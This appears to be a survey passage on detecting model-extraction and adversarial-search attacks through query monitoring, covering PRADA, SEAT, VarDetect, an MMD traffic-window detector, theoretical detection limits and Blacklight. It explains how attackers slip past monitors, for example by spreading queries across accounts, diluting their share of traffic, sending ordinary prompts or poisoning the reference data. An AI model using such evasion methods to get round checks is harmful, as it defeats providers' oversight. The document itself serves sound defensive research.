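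The traffic-sign model was harder to protect. At δ = 0.87, PRADA caught every previously published attack without a false alarm, but it missed one of the new attacks devised by Juuti and colleagues because the distances between its queries resembled those between real photographs. Raising δ to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but also produced many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car, which sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached. Pictures of the same sign are close to one another and far from pictures of other signs, so even an honest customer produces an uneven set of distances. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every deployment.

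Excluding the car, the false positive rate at 0.94 was 0.1% per chunk of 50 queries. Each simulated customer sent 120 chunks, or 6,000 queries, so if false alarms were independent across chunks, about 11% of honest customers would trigger at least one. In practice, the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on a smaller number of customers with unusual habits.

Detection needs little memory. Storing the comparison images for a customer who sent 6,000 queries took 1 to 30 megabytes, and text would take less.

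PRADA is weaker against adaptive attackers. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the algorithm and the threshold could avoid detection by sending at least three to ten times as many additional queries as the attack required. PRADA therefore makes extraction considerably harder but does not prevent it. It also examines each account separately. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that per-account monitors caught essentially none of the campaigns spread over 50 accounts.

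Later image attacks exposed a more basic weakness in PRADA. *D-ADD* (2025) tested it against KnockoffNets, an attack that queries a model with ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection, such as photographs of clothing sent to a model that reads digits. PRADA works well against attacks that alter images in small steps but is insensitive to this one, probably because the pictures are natural and nobody controls the distances between them, so the distances look much like those between an honest customer's queries. PRADA also has no record of what the model is for, so it can't flag pictures of shirts sent to a digit reader, which a person would immediately recognize as out of place.

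### Learned representations

Pal and colleagues designed VarDetect to catch such attacks by comparing a user's queries with the model's training data. VarDetect first converts each image into a list of 32 numbers, because comparing pixels works poorly when two photographs of the same sign can differ in almost every pixel. The conversion uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into these numbers and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them.

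An ordinary autoencoder might not separate suspicious images from normal ones, so Pal and colleagues trained theirs on two sets. One was the owner's training data, and the other was the same images blended with random noise, which stood in for the attack queries the owner lacks. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction and also pushed all 32 numbers in each image's code towards 0 for normal images and towards 5 for noisy ones. The encoder was not trained on any real attacks, but it placed attack queries closer to the noisy images than to the normal ones.

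VarDetect keeps the last 100 queries from each user and compares their codes with those of the training data, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The calculation starts from a similarity function K(a, b), which equals its maximum when two codes are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a set of queries A and a set of training images B,

MMD² = average K within A + average K within B − 2 × average K between A and B

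If both sets come from the same source, a query is about as similar to a training image as to another query, and the MMD is close to 0. If the queries form a separate cluster, the last term shrinks and the MMD grows. VarDetect averages the MMD over many small random samples to save computation and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. Because it compares whole sets, an honest user can send an occasional strange image without triggering the alarm.

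Pal and colleagues tested models for clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect raised an alarm for all three main attacks on every model and for none of the honest users, who included people sending classes that the model had never seen, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. They then measured how good a surrogate each attacker could train with a budget of 100,000 queries, with and without VarDetect blocking the account:

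| Queries used for extraction | Clothing | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 25% → 8% | 69% → 5% | 51% → 15% |
| Altered versions of relevant images | 85% → 76% | 90% → 54% | 71% → 41% |
| Unrelated photographs | 81% → 12% | 94% → 7% | 93% → 16% |

The figures show the surrogate's accuracy without and then with the detector. VarDetect made attacks with unrelated photographs almost worthless, leaving the clothing surrogate's accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten kinds of clothing. It was much less effective against attackers who started with relevant images. Their clothing surrogate still reached 76%, probably because their early queries resemble those of honest users and improve the surrogate a great deal before the detector raises an alarm.

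For these measurements, Pal and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.25. At that setting, VarDetect also flagged the honest users with unfamiliar classes on two of the three models. An owner whose customers use a model for slightly unexpected purposes would have to choose between annoying them and giving up some protection. Pal and colleagues report whether each simulated type of user triggered an alarm, so their results don't give a false positive rate for a population of real customers.

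An account may also mix honest and malicious queries, for example when several people share it and only one is extracting the model. With the 0.25 threshold, VarDetect detected all but one of the main attacks when 15% of the account's queries served extraction. It detected the remaining attack, which sent unrelated photographs to the traffic-sign model, at 25%. At 5%, it missed all three attacks on the clothing model. In a test on handwritten digits, VarDetect also detected attackers who knew the encoder's internal workings, though Pal and colleagues tried only one kind of adaptation there.

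Like VarDetect, *FDINet* (2023) compares a user's queries with the owner's training data, measuring how far their features deviate from those of the training set. It needs only 50 queries to raise an alarm and detected two published attacks with 100% accuracy. It also looks for accounts whose queries deviate in similar ways, since these may belong to one attacker. Both detectors need the owner's training data, which a cloud platform that only hosts the model may not have.

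SEAT (similarity encoder by adversarial training), which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, also uses a trained encoder but looks for similarities among an account's own queries. Zhao and colleagues summarise its premise as a difference between extraction queries and benign ones in how similar the queries are to one another. An attack that generates variations on a few images leaves many near-copies in the account's history, while an honest customer sends few. Through adversarial training, which uses deliberately difficult examples, SEAT's encoder learns to place an image and its altered versions close together, even when the alterations were chosen to make a neural network treat them as different.

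SEAT flags an account when too many of its query pairs are similar, and the provider can then close the account. An account with 100 queries has 4,950 pairs. If an extractor's 100 queries are 20 versions each of five images, 950 of those pairs are similar, whereas 100 unrelated holiday photographs might contain two or three similar pairs.

According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts across 13 sets of image queries in its original evaluation, and adaptive attackers needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts as before. The increase in accounts is a more useful measure of success than a detection rate because it helps estimate the attacker's costs. Needing 16 times as many accounts may be a small obstacle if they are free and take a minute to open, but it could make extraction unprofitable if each requires a verified company and a deposit.

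### The same detectors on text

In a 2026 comparison, Liu, Guo and Dong tested how well PRADA and SEAT work on queries to language models. They kept each detector's original scoring and, as in the original designs, used PRADA to classify streams of queries and SEAT to classify accounts. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods, and the honest ones came from sources such as film reviews, news articles, reading-comprehension questions and real medical questions to a chatbot. Each stream or account was entirely honest or entirely malicious, which should be the easiest case for detectors of this kind.

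| Detector | Honest streams or accounts flagged | Attacking streams or accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| SEAT | 14.3% | 15.0% |

Both detectors did about as well as chance. In a service with 1,000 honest accounts and ten extractors, PRADA's rates mean it would flag 516 honest accounts and about five extractors. An operator who flagged the same number of accounts at random would catch about as many extractors. SEAT would flag fewer honest accounts, about 143, but only one or two extractors. Most of the honest text came from standard research data sets, so the rates would be somewhat different with real customers. Even so, results this close to chance give little reason to expect either detector to work on a live text service without major changes.

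PRADA misses attackers because text extraction rarely produces the spikes it looks for in the distances between queries. A program can change every pixel of an image by a set amount, but there is no equivalent small change to a sentence. The extraction queries in the test were mostly ordinary-looking sentences and questions, and nobody controls the distances between them. The same is true of the pictures in KnockoffNets.

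The distances between honest users' text queries don't fit the bell curve as well as the distances between their image queries do. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRADA's assumption about distances is brittle when text embeddings replace images. A likely cause is that people ask several questions about one topic and then move to another, or paste different documents under the same instruction. This mixes short and long distances, as the self-driving car's pictures of road signs did. A language model also returns text instead of a class, so PRADA can't use classes to limit its comparisons to similar queries, as it did with images.

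SEAT relies on similar pairs of queries, which no longer indicate an attack when the target is a language model. The image attacks it targets need many variations of one picture to find where a classifier changes its answer. Training a surrogate of a language model generally benefits more from varied questions, since a near-duplicate costs as much as a new question and teaches the surrogate less. An extractor may therefore repeat itself less than an honest customer who rewords a request until the answer is satisfactory. Liu and colleagues re-fitted SEAT to traffic windows. Letting this version also flag windows with unusually few similar pairs raised its average true positive rate from 33.9% to 78.2%, but nearly doubled its false positive rate to 13.0%.

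Looking for unusual individual messages doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues also tested DATE, a general detector of anomalous text, on single extraction queries. It gave a randomly chosen attack query a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen honest one 49.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A method based on the distance from typical honest queries reached 70.1%, still far below its results in the setting it was built for.

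The test did not include VarDetect, whose original form would be awkward to use on text. A traffic-sign classifier has a narrow purpose, so honest customers will probably send images like those it was trained on, but a general language model learns from such a broad range of text that almost any question resembles something in its training data. Past queries from honest customers are a more useful reference, and MMD can compare new queries with them just as easily.

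## Detecting extraction in language-model traffic

Liu and colleagues' detector measures how far the queries in a traffic window differ, as a group, from past benign traffic. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than normal for benign traffic. The operator can set it up without examples of extraction or the model's training data.

### How the traffic-window detector works

The operator starts with a store of past queries that are probably benign. A small open model called bge-small-en-v1.5 turns each of them into an embedding, and does the same for every query in the new window. The detector then draws a random sample of benign queries, as many as the window holds, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups, the measure that VarDetect uses on images. In full, it is

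MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x₁ to x_m are the embeddings of the benign sample, y₁ to y_n are those of the window, and k is the similarity of two embeddings. As in VarDetect, the first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the third is twice the average similarity between the groups. The first two terms leave out comparisons of a query with itself, because these perfect matches would inflate the result. The result can therefore fall slightly below 0 for two samples from the same source.

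The similarity function is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2h²)), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between two embeddings and h, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With a small h, only near-identical questions count as similar, while a large h also counts questions on the same topic. Liu and colleagues start from the median distance between benign embeddings and average four versions of k, with h at half, one, two and four times that median.

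Suppose a service's customers ask about flu half the time and request poems the other half. For simplicity, let k be 1 for two queries on the same topic and 0 otherwise. Two random benign queries share a topic half the time, so the first term of MMD² is 0.5. An extractor who mainly wants medical knowledge sends 90% flu questions and 10% poem requests. Two of these queries share a topic with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and an extractor query and a benign query share a topic half the time. The MMD² is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32, while a benign window would score 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The extractor sends only queries that customers also send daily, but in unusual proportions.

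The detector sets its threshold by drawing 1,000 pairs of benign traffic samples, calculating the MMD² of each pair, and taking the 95th percentile. It then compares each new window of traffic with 20 different benign samples and flags the window if the average MMD² exceeds the threshold.

A threshold at the 95th percentile would be expected to flag 5% of benign windows, but the measured rate was 0.3%. Averaging probably explains most of the gap. A single comparison is sometimes high because of an unlucky benign sample, but an average over 20 samples rarely is. The detector flagged 5.3% of benign windows when Liu and colleagues used one sample per window, and 0.3% when they used five.

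Each comparison of two groups of 1,500 queries involves about 4.5 million pairs, which is little work for a computer. In a timing test on one pair of data sets, the full procedure took about 1.3 seconds per window. A service with ten million queries a day produces about 6,700 windows, which one machine could check in a few hours at that speed.

### Results on 14 pairs of query sets

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of query sets, each with one attack set and one benign set. The attack queries came from the same four extraction methods they used to test the original PRADA and SEAT. One method generates medical questions, another wraps reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and the other two build queries from Wikipedia text, sometimes as strings of random words. Each benign set came from a single collection, and only the medical pair used real conversations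 with a chatbot.

They kept 80% of each benign set as the reference and drew the benign test queries from the other 20%. Each test window had 1,500 queries, which were all benign, all attacks, or a mix. Attack queries made up between 5% and 50% of the mixed windows, as they might if an extractor also sent ordinary questions or if the window covered several customers.

| Detector | Benign windows flagged | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
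|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, re-fitted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, re-fitted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |
| Average distance from the benign centre | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |

The right-hand columns show the share of attack windows each detector flagged. MMD's false positive rate amounts to six alarms in 2,100 benign windows.

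Liu and colleagues gave PRADA and SEAT the same embeddings and windows as MMD, and let them flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. The adapted versions did much better than the originals, which performed at about chance on text, but PRADA still missed about a fifth of the windows that contained only attack queries. Sun and colleagues separately applied a PRADA-style test to text embeddings, and it did not flag their extraction queries.

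Both detectors' false-alarm rates also varied greatly with the kind of text. The re-fitted SEAT flagged no benign windows in a set of yes-or-no questions but 44% of those in a set of news articles, where PRADA flagged 41%. An operator who calibrates such a detector on one kind of traffic therefore cannot reliably predict how it will behave on another.

The method in the last row measures how far each query lies from the centre of benign traffic and averages these distances over the window. It catches more of the windows with 5% attack queries than MMD does, but it flags one benign window in seven. On a service with 6,700 benign windows a day, it would raise about 950 false alarms a day, compared with 20 for MMD.

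Scoring queries one at a time can also miss an attack entirely. A related method groups benign queries into clusters and scores each new query by its distance from them. In three of the 14 pairs, it flagged none of the windows made up entirely of attack queries, probably because those queries were closer to the clusters than many benign queries were. MMD can still detect such a window, because a group of queries that is too typical also differs from normal traffic.

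MMD averaged 59.0% at a 5% share, but its results varied widely between pairs. It caught every window that contained the template questions, but only 4% of windows in two pairs where the attacker sent Wikipedia text and the benign queries were questions about Wikipedia articles. At a 10% share, it caught only 61% and 51% in those two pairs. In the medical pair, the closest of the 14 to a real chatbot service, it caught 47% of windows at a 5% share and all of them at 10%.

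### Small shares and large windows

Detection falls steeply when the attacker's share of queries in the window drops from 10% to 5%, because the expected MMD² is proportional to the square of that share. In the example with flu and poems, a window in which the extractor supplies 10% of the queries contains 54% flu questions. Its MMD² is 0.5 + 0.54² + 0.46² − 1 = 0.0032, a hundredth of the 0.32 for a window of attack queries alone. At a 5% share it is 0.0008, which random differences between benign samples easily hide.

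These random differences shrink as the window grows. Liu and colleagues tested the detector with different window sizes on five of the pairs. With 100 queries per window, it caught 1.2% of windows at a 5% attack share and 4.8% at a 10% share. With 1,500 queries, it caught 74.4% and 93.6%. The false positive rate stayed between 0% and 1.2%.

The random variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to the window size, so if the attacker's share of traffic halves, the operator needs a window about four times as large. An attacker who supplies 1% of the traffic would be about as visible in a window of 37,500 queries as one who supplies 5% is in a window of 1,500.

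This makes a single window for the whole service unpromising for large providers. On a service with ten million queries a day, attackers would have to send 500,000 queries a day to reach a 5% share. Sun and colleagues copied a grading skill with 2,000 queries, which would be 0.02% of one day's traffic. The operator would therefore need separate windows for single accounts or small groups of accounts, where an extractor's share is much larger.

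The tests give little evidence of how the detector would treat honest customers in such windows. Liu and colleagues drew each benign window at random from a whole collection, so it had the same mix of topics as the reference. A real customer asks mostly about one job or interest. In the example, a nurse who asks only about flu would score 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, well above the extractor's 0.32. The false positive rate of 0.3% applies to windows that mix many people's queries, and the rate for single accounts is probably much higher. An operator could compare each account with similar customers or with its own history, although a new account has no history.

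Accounts with little traffic also fill a window slowly. A customer who sends 50 queries a day takes a month to reach 1,500, and an extractor who needs only 300 queries, the smaller of the budgets Sun and colleagues used, never reaches that number.

### Attackers who take the detector into account

Liu and colleagues also tested two adaptive attackers, whose target was a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

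| Attacker | Windows flagged at a 5% share | At 10% or more | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| First adaptive attacker | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Second adaptive attacker | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The adaptive attackers lowered detection by 14 and 6 percentage points, and only at the smallest share. Adapting also left them with a clearly worse surrogate. Guessing would label about half of the reviews correctly, so the adaptive attackers lost roughly a third of the unaware attacker's advantage over guessing.

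This is a good result for the defender, but it comes from one simple classifier. An attacker copying a general language model has many more useful queries to choose from and might lose less by avoiding the suspicious ones. Liu and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attackers are possible, and they do not claim that the detector fully protects against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

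### Attack queries in the benign reference

The detector treats its reference traffic as benign, but if an extractor went unnoticed in the past, that traffic includes the extractor's queries. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding attack queries to the reference traffic and recalculating the threshold. These figures come from a single run, so the first row differs slightly from the main results.

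| Attack queries in the reference | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When attack queries make up 5% of the reference, the detector flags most clean windows and passes almost every window with a 5% attack share, because MMD measures only the difference between the window and the reference. If attack queries make up a share r of the window and a share c of the reference, the expected MMD² is proportional to (r − c)². A window with 5% attack queries therefore matches the contaminated reference, while a clean window and a window with 10% attack queries each differ from it by five percentage points. The detector flags 62.7% of the clean windows and 57.4% of the windows with 10% attack queries, close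 to the 59.7% it flags when the reference is clean and the windows contain 5% attack queries.

Contamination of 1% is harder to notice. False alarms do not increase, and detection at a 10% share hardly changes, but detection at a 5% share falls by almost half.

A single extractor will rarely account for even 1% of a large service's pooled traffic. Extraction is more likely to distort the reference traffic when the reference covers only one account or a small group. If a customer has been extracting since the account opened, a detector that compares the account with its own history will not flag the extraction.

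An operator still has to update the reference, because customers' questions change with the news, the season and the product's features, and an old reference would eventually make normal traffic look suspicious. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of queries, controlling what is added to it later, and regularly repeating the benign-against-benign calibration.

### A limit on every query-only detector

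Attacks are also harder for detectors other than MMD to catch when they make up a small share of traffic or use ordinary-looking queries. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the performance of any detector that sees only the queries in a window.

The calculation uses the total variation distance, which measures how much two sources of random outcomes differ. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no outcomes in common. Here, D is the distance between attack and benign queries. In the example, a query is about flu with probability 0.9 if it comes from the extractor and 0.5 if it comes from a customer, so D is 0.4.

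The limit follows in three steps:

1. Any detector, however complicated, divides all possible windows into those it flags and those it passes. Its true positive rate is the probability that an attack window falls into the flagged set, and its false positive rate is the same probability for a benign window. By the definition above, the gap between the two rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between attack windows and benign windows.
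2. Each query in an attack window comes from an attacker with probability r and from a customer otherwise. If A and P are the probabilities of some set of queries under attack and benign traffic, the mixed traffic has the probability (1 − r)P + rA. This differs from P by r(A − P), so the distance for one query is r × D.
3. Now turn a benign window into an attack window by replacing its n independent queries one at a time. Each replacement adds at most r × D to the distance. Renner, in *On the Variational Distance of Independently Repeated Experiments*, states this as a general rule: the distance for n repetitions is at most n times the distance for one. No distance can exceed 1.

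Together, these steps give

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ min(1, n × r × D)

For a window of ten queries with an attack share of 5% and a D of 0.4, the limit n × r × D is 10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2, so a detector that flags 1% of benign windows can flag at most 21% of attack windows. For 1,500 queries, the limit is 30, which no longer rules out perfect detection. At that window size and attack share, the limit restricts a detector only if D is below about 0.013.

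The formula often sets the limit too high. Renner shows that the distance can grow in proportion to n only if some queries are very rare in one of the sources, such as a fixed template that ordinary customers would almost never send. Otherwise it grows no faster than the square root of n. Both topics in the example are common, so Renner's tighter bound applies, and it limits the gap between the two rates to 0.20 for a window of 100 queries and 0.79 for a window of 1,500. Even an ideal detector could not reliably detect such an extractor if its queries made up 5% of a 1,500-query window.

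More data helps as long as D is above 0. Avital and colleagues give a lower bound showing that the distance between windows grows at least in proportion to the square root of n until it levels off near its maximum. With enough independent queries, even a slight difference becomes detectable in principle.

If D is 0, the limit is 0 for windows of every size, so the detector flags attack windows as often as benign ones. Avital and colleagues express this as a guessing game. If a window is equally likely to be benign or an attack, the best possible detector guesses correctly with probability (1 + distance)/2, which is 50% when the distance is 0. Better embeddings would not change this, because there would be no difference in the text for them to represent.

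The calculation assumes that queries are independent, but people ask follow-up questions, and the order of queries may contain further clues. It also excludes information outside the queries, such as payment details and the timing of requests, which could expose an extractor whose questions look exactly like everyone else's.

Computing time also limits detection. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) studies defences that analyse the distribution of a client's queries, for models that a fairly small decision tree could compute. It proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence of this kind can both let benign clients use such a model freely and stop every extractor. The assumption is that computers cannot quickly recover a secret from many simple equations about it when some of the equations are wrong.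 In these cases D may be well above 0, but no detector can find the difference in a reasonable time. The proof does not cover large language models, but it rules out a guarantee that holds for every kind of model.

### The lifecycle benchmark

In October 2026, the MMD detector failed completely on one set of extraction queries. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six extraction methods and ten defences, using the same models, query budgets and tests wherever the methods allowed. Their benchmark covers extraction from the first query to the finished surrogate model. Three of the defences (MMD, PRADA and SEAT) detect extraction queries, six change the model's answers, and one examines finished models for signs of copying.

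The three detectors were tested on two sets of 1,000 extraction queries each. The first set came from SeqKD, a method that draws its queries from a fixed pool. Real users' chatbot prompts make up 80% of the pool, and the rest comes from 11 public collections of questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and general knowledge. The second set came from QEDKS, which generates its own queries. It consisted of three seed questions, 498 questions built from templates, and 499 follow-up questions. QEDKS also generated the medical questions in the earlier tests.

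| Detector | SeqKD windows flagged (fixed pool) | QEDKS windows flagged (generated) | Benign windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT detected every window of generated questions but almost none of the windows drawn from the fixed pool. PRADA detected hardly anything. Three more of the benchmark's extraction methods take their queries from the same pool and differ from SeqKD in how they train the surrogate. That difference does not appear in the queries, so the detectors would probably have missed these methods too.

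The windows in this test held only 50 queries, so each set of extraction queries filled 20 windows, and a rate of 5% means one window. The benign column is much less reliable because Liu, Zhao and colleagues used 16 of their 20 benign windows for calibration, which left four for measuring false alarms. Each flagged window therefore adds 25 percentage points to the false positive rate, and PRADA's 25% is a single window. A detector that flagged half of all benign windows would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four, so the zeros for MMD and SEAT could come from excellent detectors or nearly unusable ones.

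Liu, Zhao and colleagues also do not state where the benign queries came from, which affects how to interpret the fixed-pool result. If they came from the same pool as the extraction queries, or from the same collection of chatbot prompts, the detectors had to separate two samples from nearly the same source. D would be close to 0, and no query-only detector could have succeeded. If the benign queries came from somewhere else, the detectors missed a difference they might have found. The first explanation seems more likely, because all three detectors failed on windows containing only extraction queries.

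It is also unclear how much the undetected queries helped the extractor. On six standard tests, SeqKD's surrogate averaged 61.1% against 59.1% for QEDKS with one pair of models, and 57.6% against 63.3% with another. With the first pair, SeqKD's surrogate was about as accurate after 100 queries (60.7%) as after 10,000 (60.5%), so most of its ability probably came from the capable open model that training started from.

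### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies share two authors, Liu and Dong. QEDKS is the only extraction method tested in both, and in both the MMD detector flagged every window that consisted only of QEDKS queries. Each window held 1,500 queries in the earlier study and 50 in the benchmark.

The smaller windows do not convincingly explain the failure on SeqKD. Small windows make it hard to find a few attack queries among many benign ones, but the benchmark's attack windows contained no benign queries. Liu, Guo and Dong detected nearly all windows of 100 queries when at least a quarter of the queries were attacks. The benchmark also used a different embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but that model had worked about as well as the default in the earlier study.

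The source of the queries explains more. None of the 14 attack sets in the earlier study consisted mainly of real users' prompts. In many pairs, the detector had to distinguish encyclopedia text from film reviews or news, which is fairly easy. It did worst when the attack text most resembled the benign text, such as when Wikipedia passages were mixed with questions about Wikipedia. SeqKD's queries are an extreme case of this problem because most of them came from real chatbot users.

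The MMD results are therefore compatible. An operator can expect good detection of extractors who use templates or generated questions, provided that their queries make up a large enough share of a window. For extractors who send ordinary users' prompts, the only available test had a detection rate of 0%, though the origin of its benign traffic is unknown. A more informative test would take the attack and benign queries from different groups of real users and use windows of at least 1,000 queries.

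The results for PRADA are harder to reconcile. On the medical questions, the re-fitted version in the earlier study flagged every pure attack window, but the benchmark's version flagged no QEDKS windows. Two differences could explain this. The benchmark's version could flag only unusually high scores, although the earlier study had found that extraction can also produce unusually low ones. Its windows also held only 50 queries, fewer than the 100 distances that the original PRADA collects before it makes any decision.

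## Detecting repeated similar queries that search for errors

PRADA and SEAT struggle to detect language-model extraction because extractors send varied, ordinary-looking queries. An attacker searching for errors has less freedom to vary their queries, because they are looking for a slightly changed version of one particular input that the model gets wrong. Their queries are therefore mostly near-copies of that input, and a detector that stores earlier queries can look for them.

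### Why a search for errors needs near-copies

The attacker starts from a photograph x that the model classifies correctly and looks for an altered version x′ that the model classifies differently, with the difference ‖x′ − x‖ below a small limit ε. Without the weights, the attacker has to compare the model's answers to slightly different versions of the photograph. These comparisons are informative only if the versions are close together, and x′ must also be close to x.

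The search usually takes many queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested five published attacks on image classifiers, and successful attacks typically needed several hundred to tens of thousands of queries. Consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen photographs.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting this search rather than the altered image it produces, because detectors that examine single inputs had a poor record. Their approach misses attackers who search on a surrogate model, since altered images that fool a surrogate often fool the original too. They suggest also training the protected model on altered images made with other models (ensemble adversarial training). Li, Shan and colleagues tested this combination on a classifier of small photographs.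 The surrogate attack they tried never succeeded, and their detector worked as well as before.

### The parts of a stateful detector

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes a structure that most of these detectors share. A feature extractor turns each query into a short description, such as an embedding or a set of hashes, and a query store keeps the descriptions of earlier queries. The detector measures the distance between a new description and the stored ones. If the distance falls below a threshold, the detector responds, for example by rejecting the query or closing the account.

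The feature extractor largely determines which queries count as similar. Chen and colleagues, like the designers of VarDetect, used an encoder instead of comparing pixels. They trained it to minimise

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of a picture and a similar-looking version of it, and e₃ and e₄ are those of two unrelated pictures. The first term pulls the similar pair together, and the second pushes the unrelated pair apart until their distance reaches m.

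Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate store of queries for each account. For every new query, it finds the k nearest stored queries, averages their distances, and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. With k = 3 and a threshold of 1, distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would trigger an alarm because their average is 0.3. A customer who accidentally uploads the same photograph twice might have distances of 0, 4 and 5, which would not trigger an alarm because their average is 3. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger an alarm if someone sent them in random order, and note that a real service may need a lower rate.

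After an alarm, the detector clears the account's store. The provider then closes the account at once, or waits for a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the alarm. Chen and colleagues measure success by the number of accounts an attacker loses. When Li, Shan and colleagues tested the detector on small photographs, the first alarm came after 52 to 54 queries on average. One of their attacks needed a median of 957 queries, so at that rate the attacker would lose about 18 accounts.

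The same tests show that this design is weak when accounts are cheap. Because the store starts empty after each alarm, the detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries. Attackers who continued despite the alarms succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack.

### Blacklight and its global table

Blacklight, the detector that Li, Shan and colleagues built, compares each query with those from all accounts. Comparing one large photograph with a million others pixel by pixel took them 23 minutes, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead. It handles a query in three steps:

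1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes usually disappear.
2. It arranges the values in one long row, cuts the row into overlapping pieces, and computes a hash of each piece. A hash is a number that a fixed calculation produces from some data, and nobody can practically work backwards from it. Blacklight also mixes a secret random value into the calculation. It keeps only the highest hashes as the fingerprint.
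3. It looks up these hashes in a table of earlier fingerprints and flags the query if it shares more than a set number with any one of them.

In a small example, each image has eight pixel values. Blacklight divides each value by 50 and drops the remainder. Each image has six overlapping pieces of three values, and the fingerprint keeps the three highest of their hashes. The detector flags a query that shares more than one hash with an earlier query. The hashes here are invented.

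| Query | Pixel values | After rounding | Hashes of the six pieces | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 60, 110, 155, 210, 205, 90, 30 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 1, 0 | 417, 902, 655, 238, 871, 120 | 902, 871, 655 |
| Altered copy | 14, 58, 113, 152, 207, 199, 93, 28 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 1, 0 | 417, 902, 655, 346, 789, 51 | 902, 789, 655 |
| Unrelated image | 220, 180, 40, 75, 130, 20, 160, 240 | 4, 3, 0, 1, 2, 0, 3, 4 | 933, 508, 417, 764, 95, 612 | 933, 764, 612 |

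The attacker changed all eight values, but seven of them still round to the same number. The eighth rounds differently, which changes the last three pieces but not the first three. The altered copy shares the hashes 902 and 655 with the original, so Blacklight flags it. The piece (0, 1, 2) appears in all three images, including the unrelated one, but its hash, 417, is too low to enter any fingerprint.

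For small colour photographs, the real system cuts the 3,072 values into 3,053 overlapping pieces of 20 values each and keeps 50 hashes. It flags a query that shares more than 25 hashes with an earlier one. Checking a query against 100,000 fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and this time hardly grows as the table does. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, so a service with ten million queries a day would need about 20 gigabytes to store one day's fingerprints. The operator can empty the table regularly, perhaps once a day, and choose a new secret value.

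In the 2020 tests, Blacklight detected every attack on four image classifiers before the attack finished, usually within seven queries. It flagged more than 95% of the queries in four of the five attacks. In the fifth, which changes its images slowly, it flagged between 62% and 95% and took 19 to 48 queries to raise the first alarm. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of individual test images.

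Attacks that use fewer queries give Blacklight less to compare. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated such attacks by keeping only an evenly spaced sample of the queries from recorded attacks. Depending on the attack type, Blacklight detected 89% to 100% of attacks when 50 queries were left, and 31% to 100% when ten were left. A provider therefore can't assume that Blacklight will perform as well as attack methods become more efficient.

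### Innocent near-copies

Honest customers also send nearly identical queries. A security camera may submit hundreds of pictures of the same empty car park, and a shopper may photograph one pair of shoes several times. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting false alarms by using each frame of 100 face videos as a query. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames, far more than its false positive rate for unrelated photographs would suggest. PIHA, which uses a different kind of image hash, flagged 23.66%.

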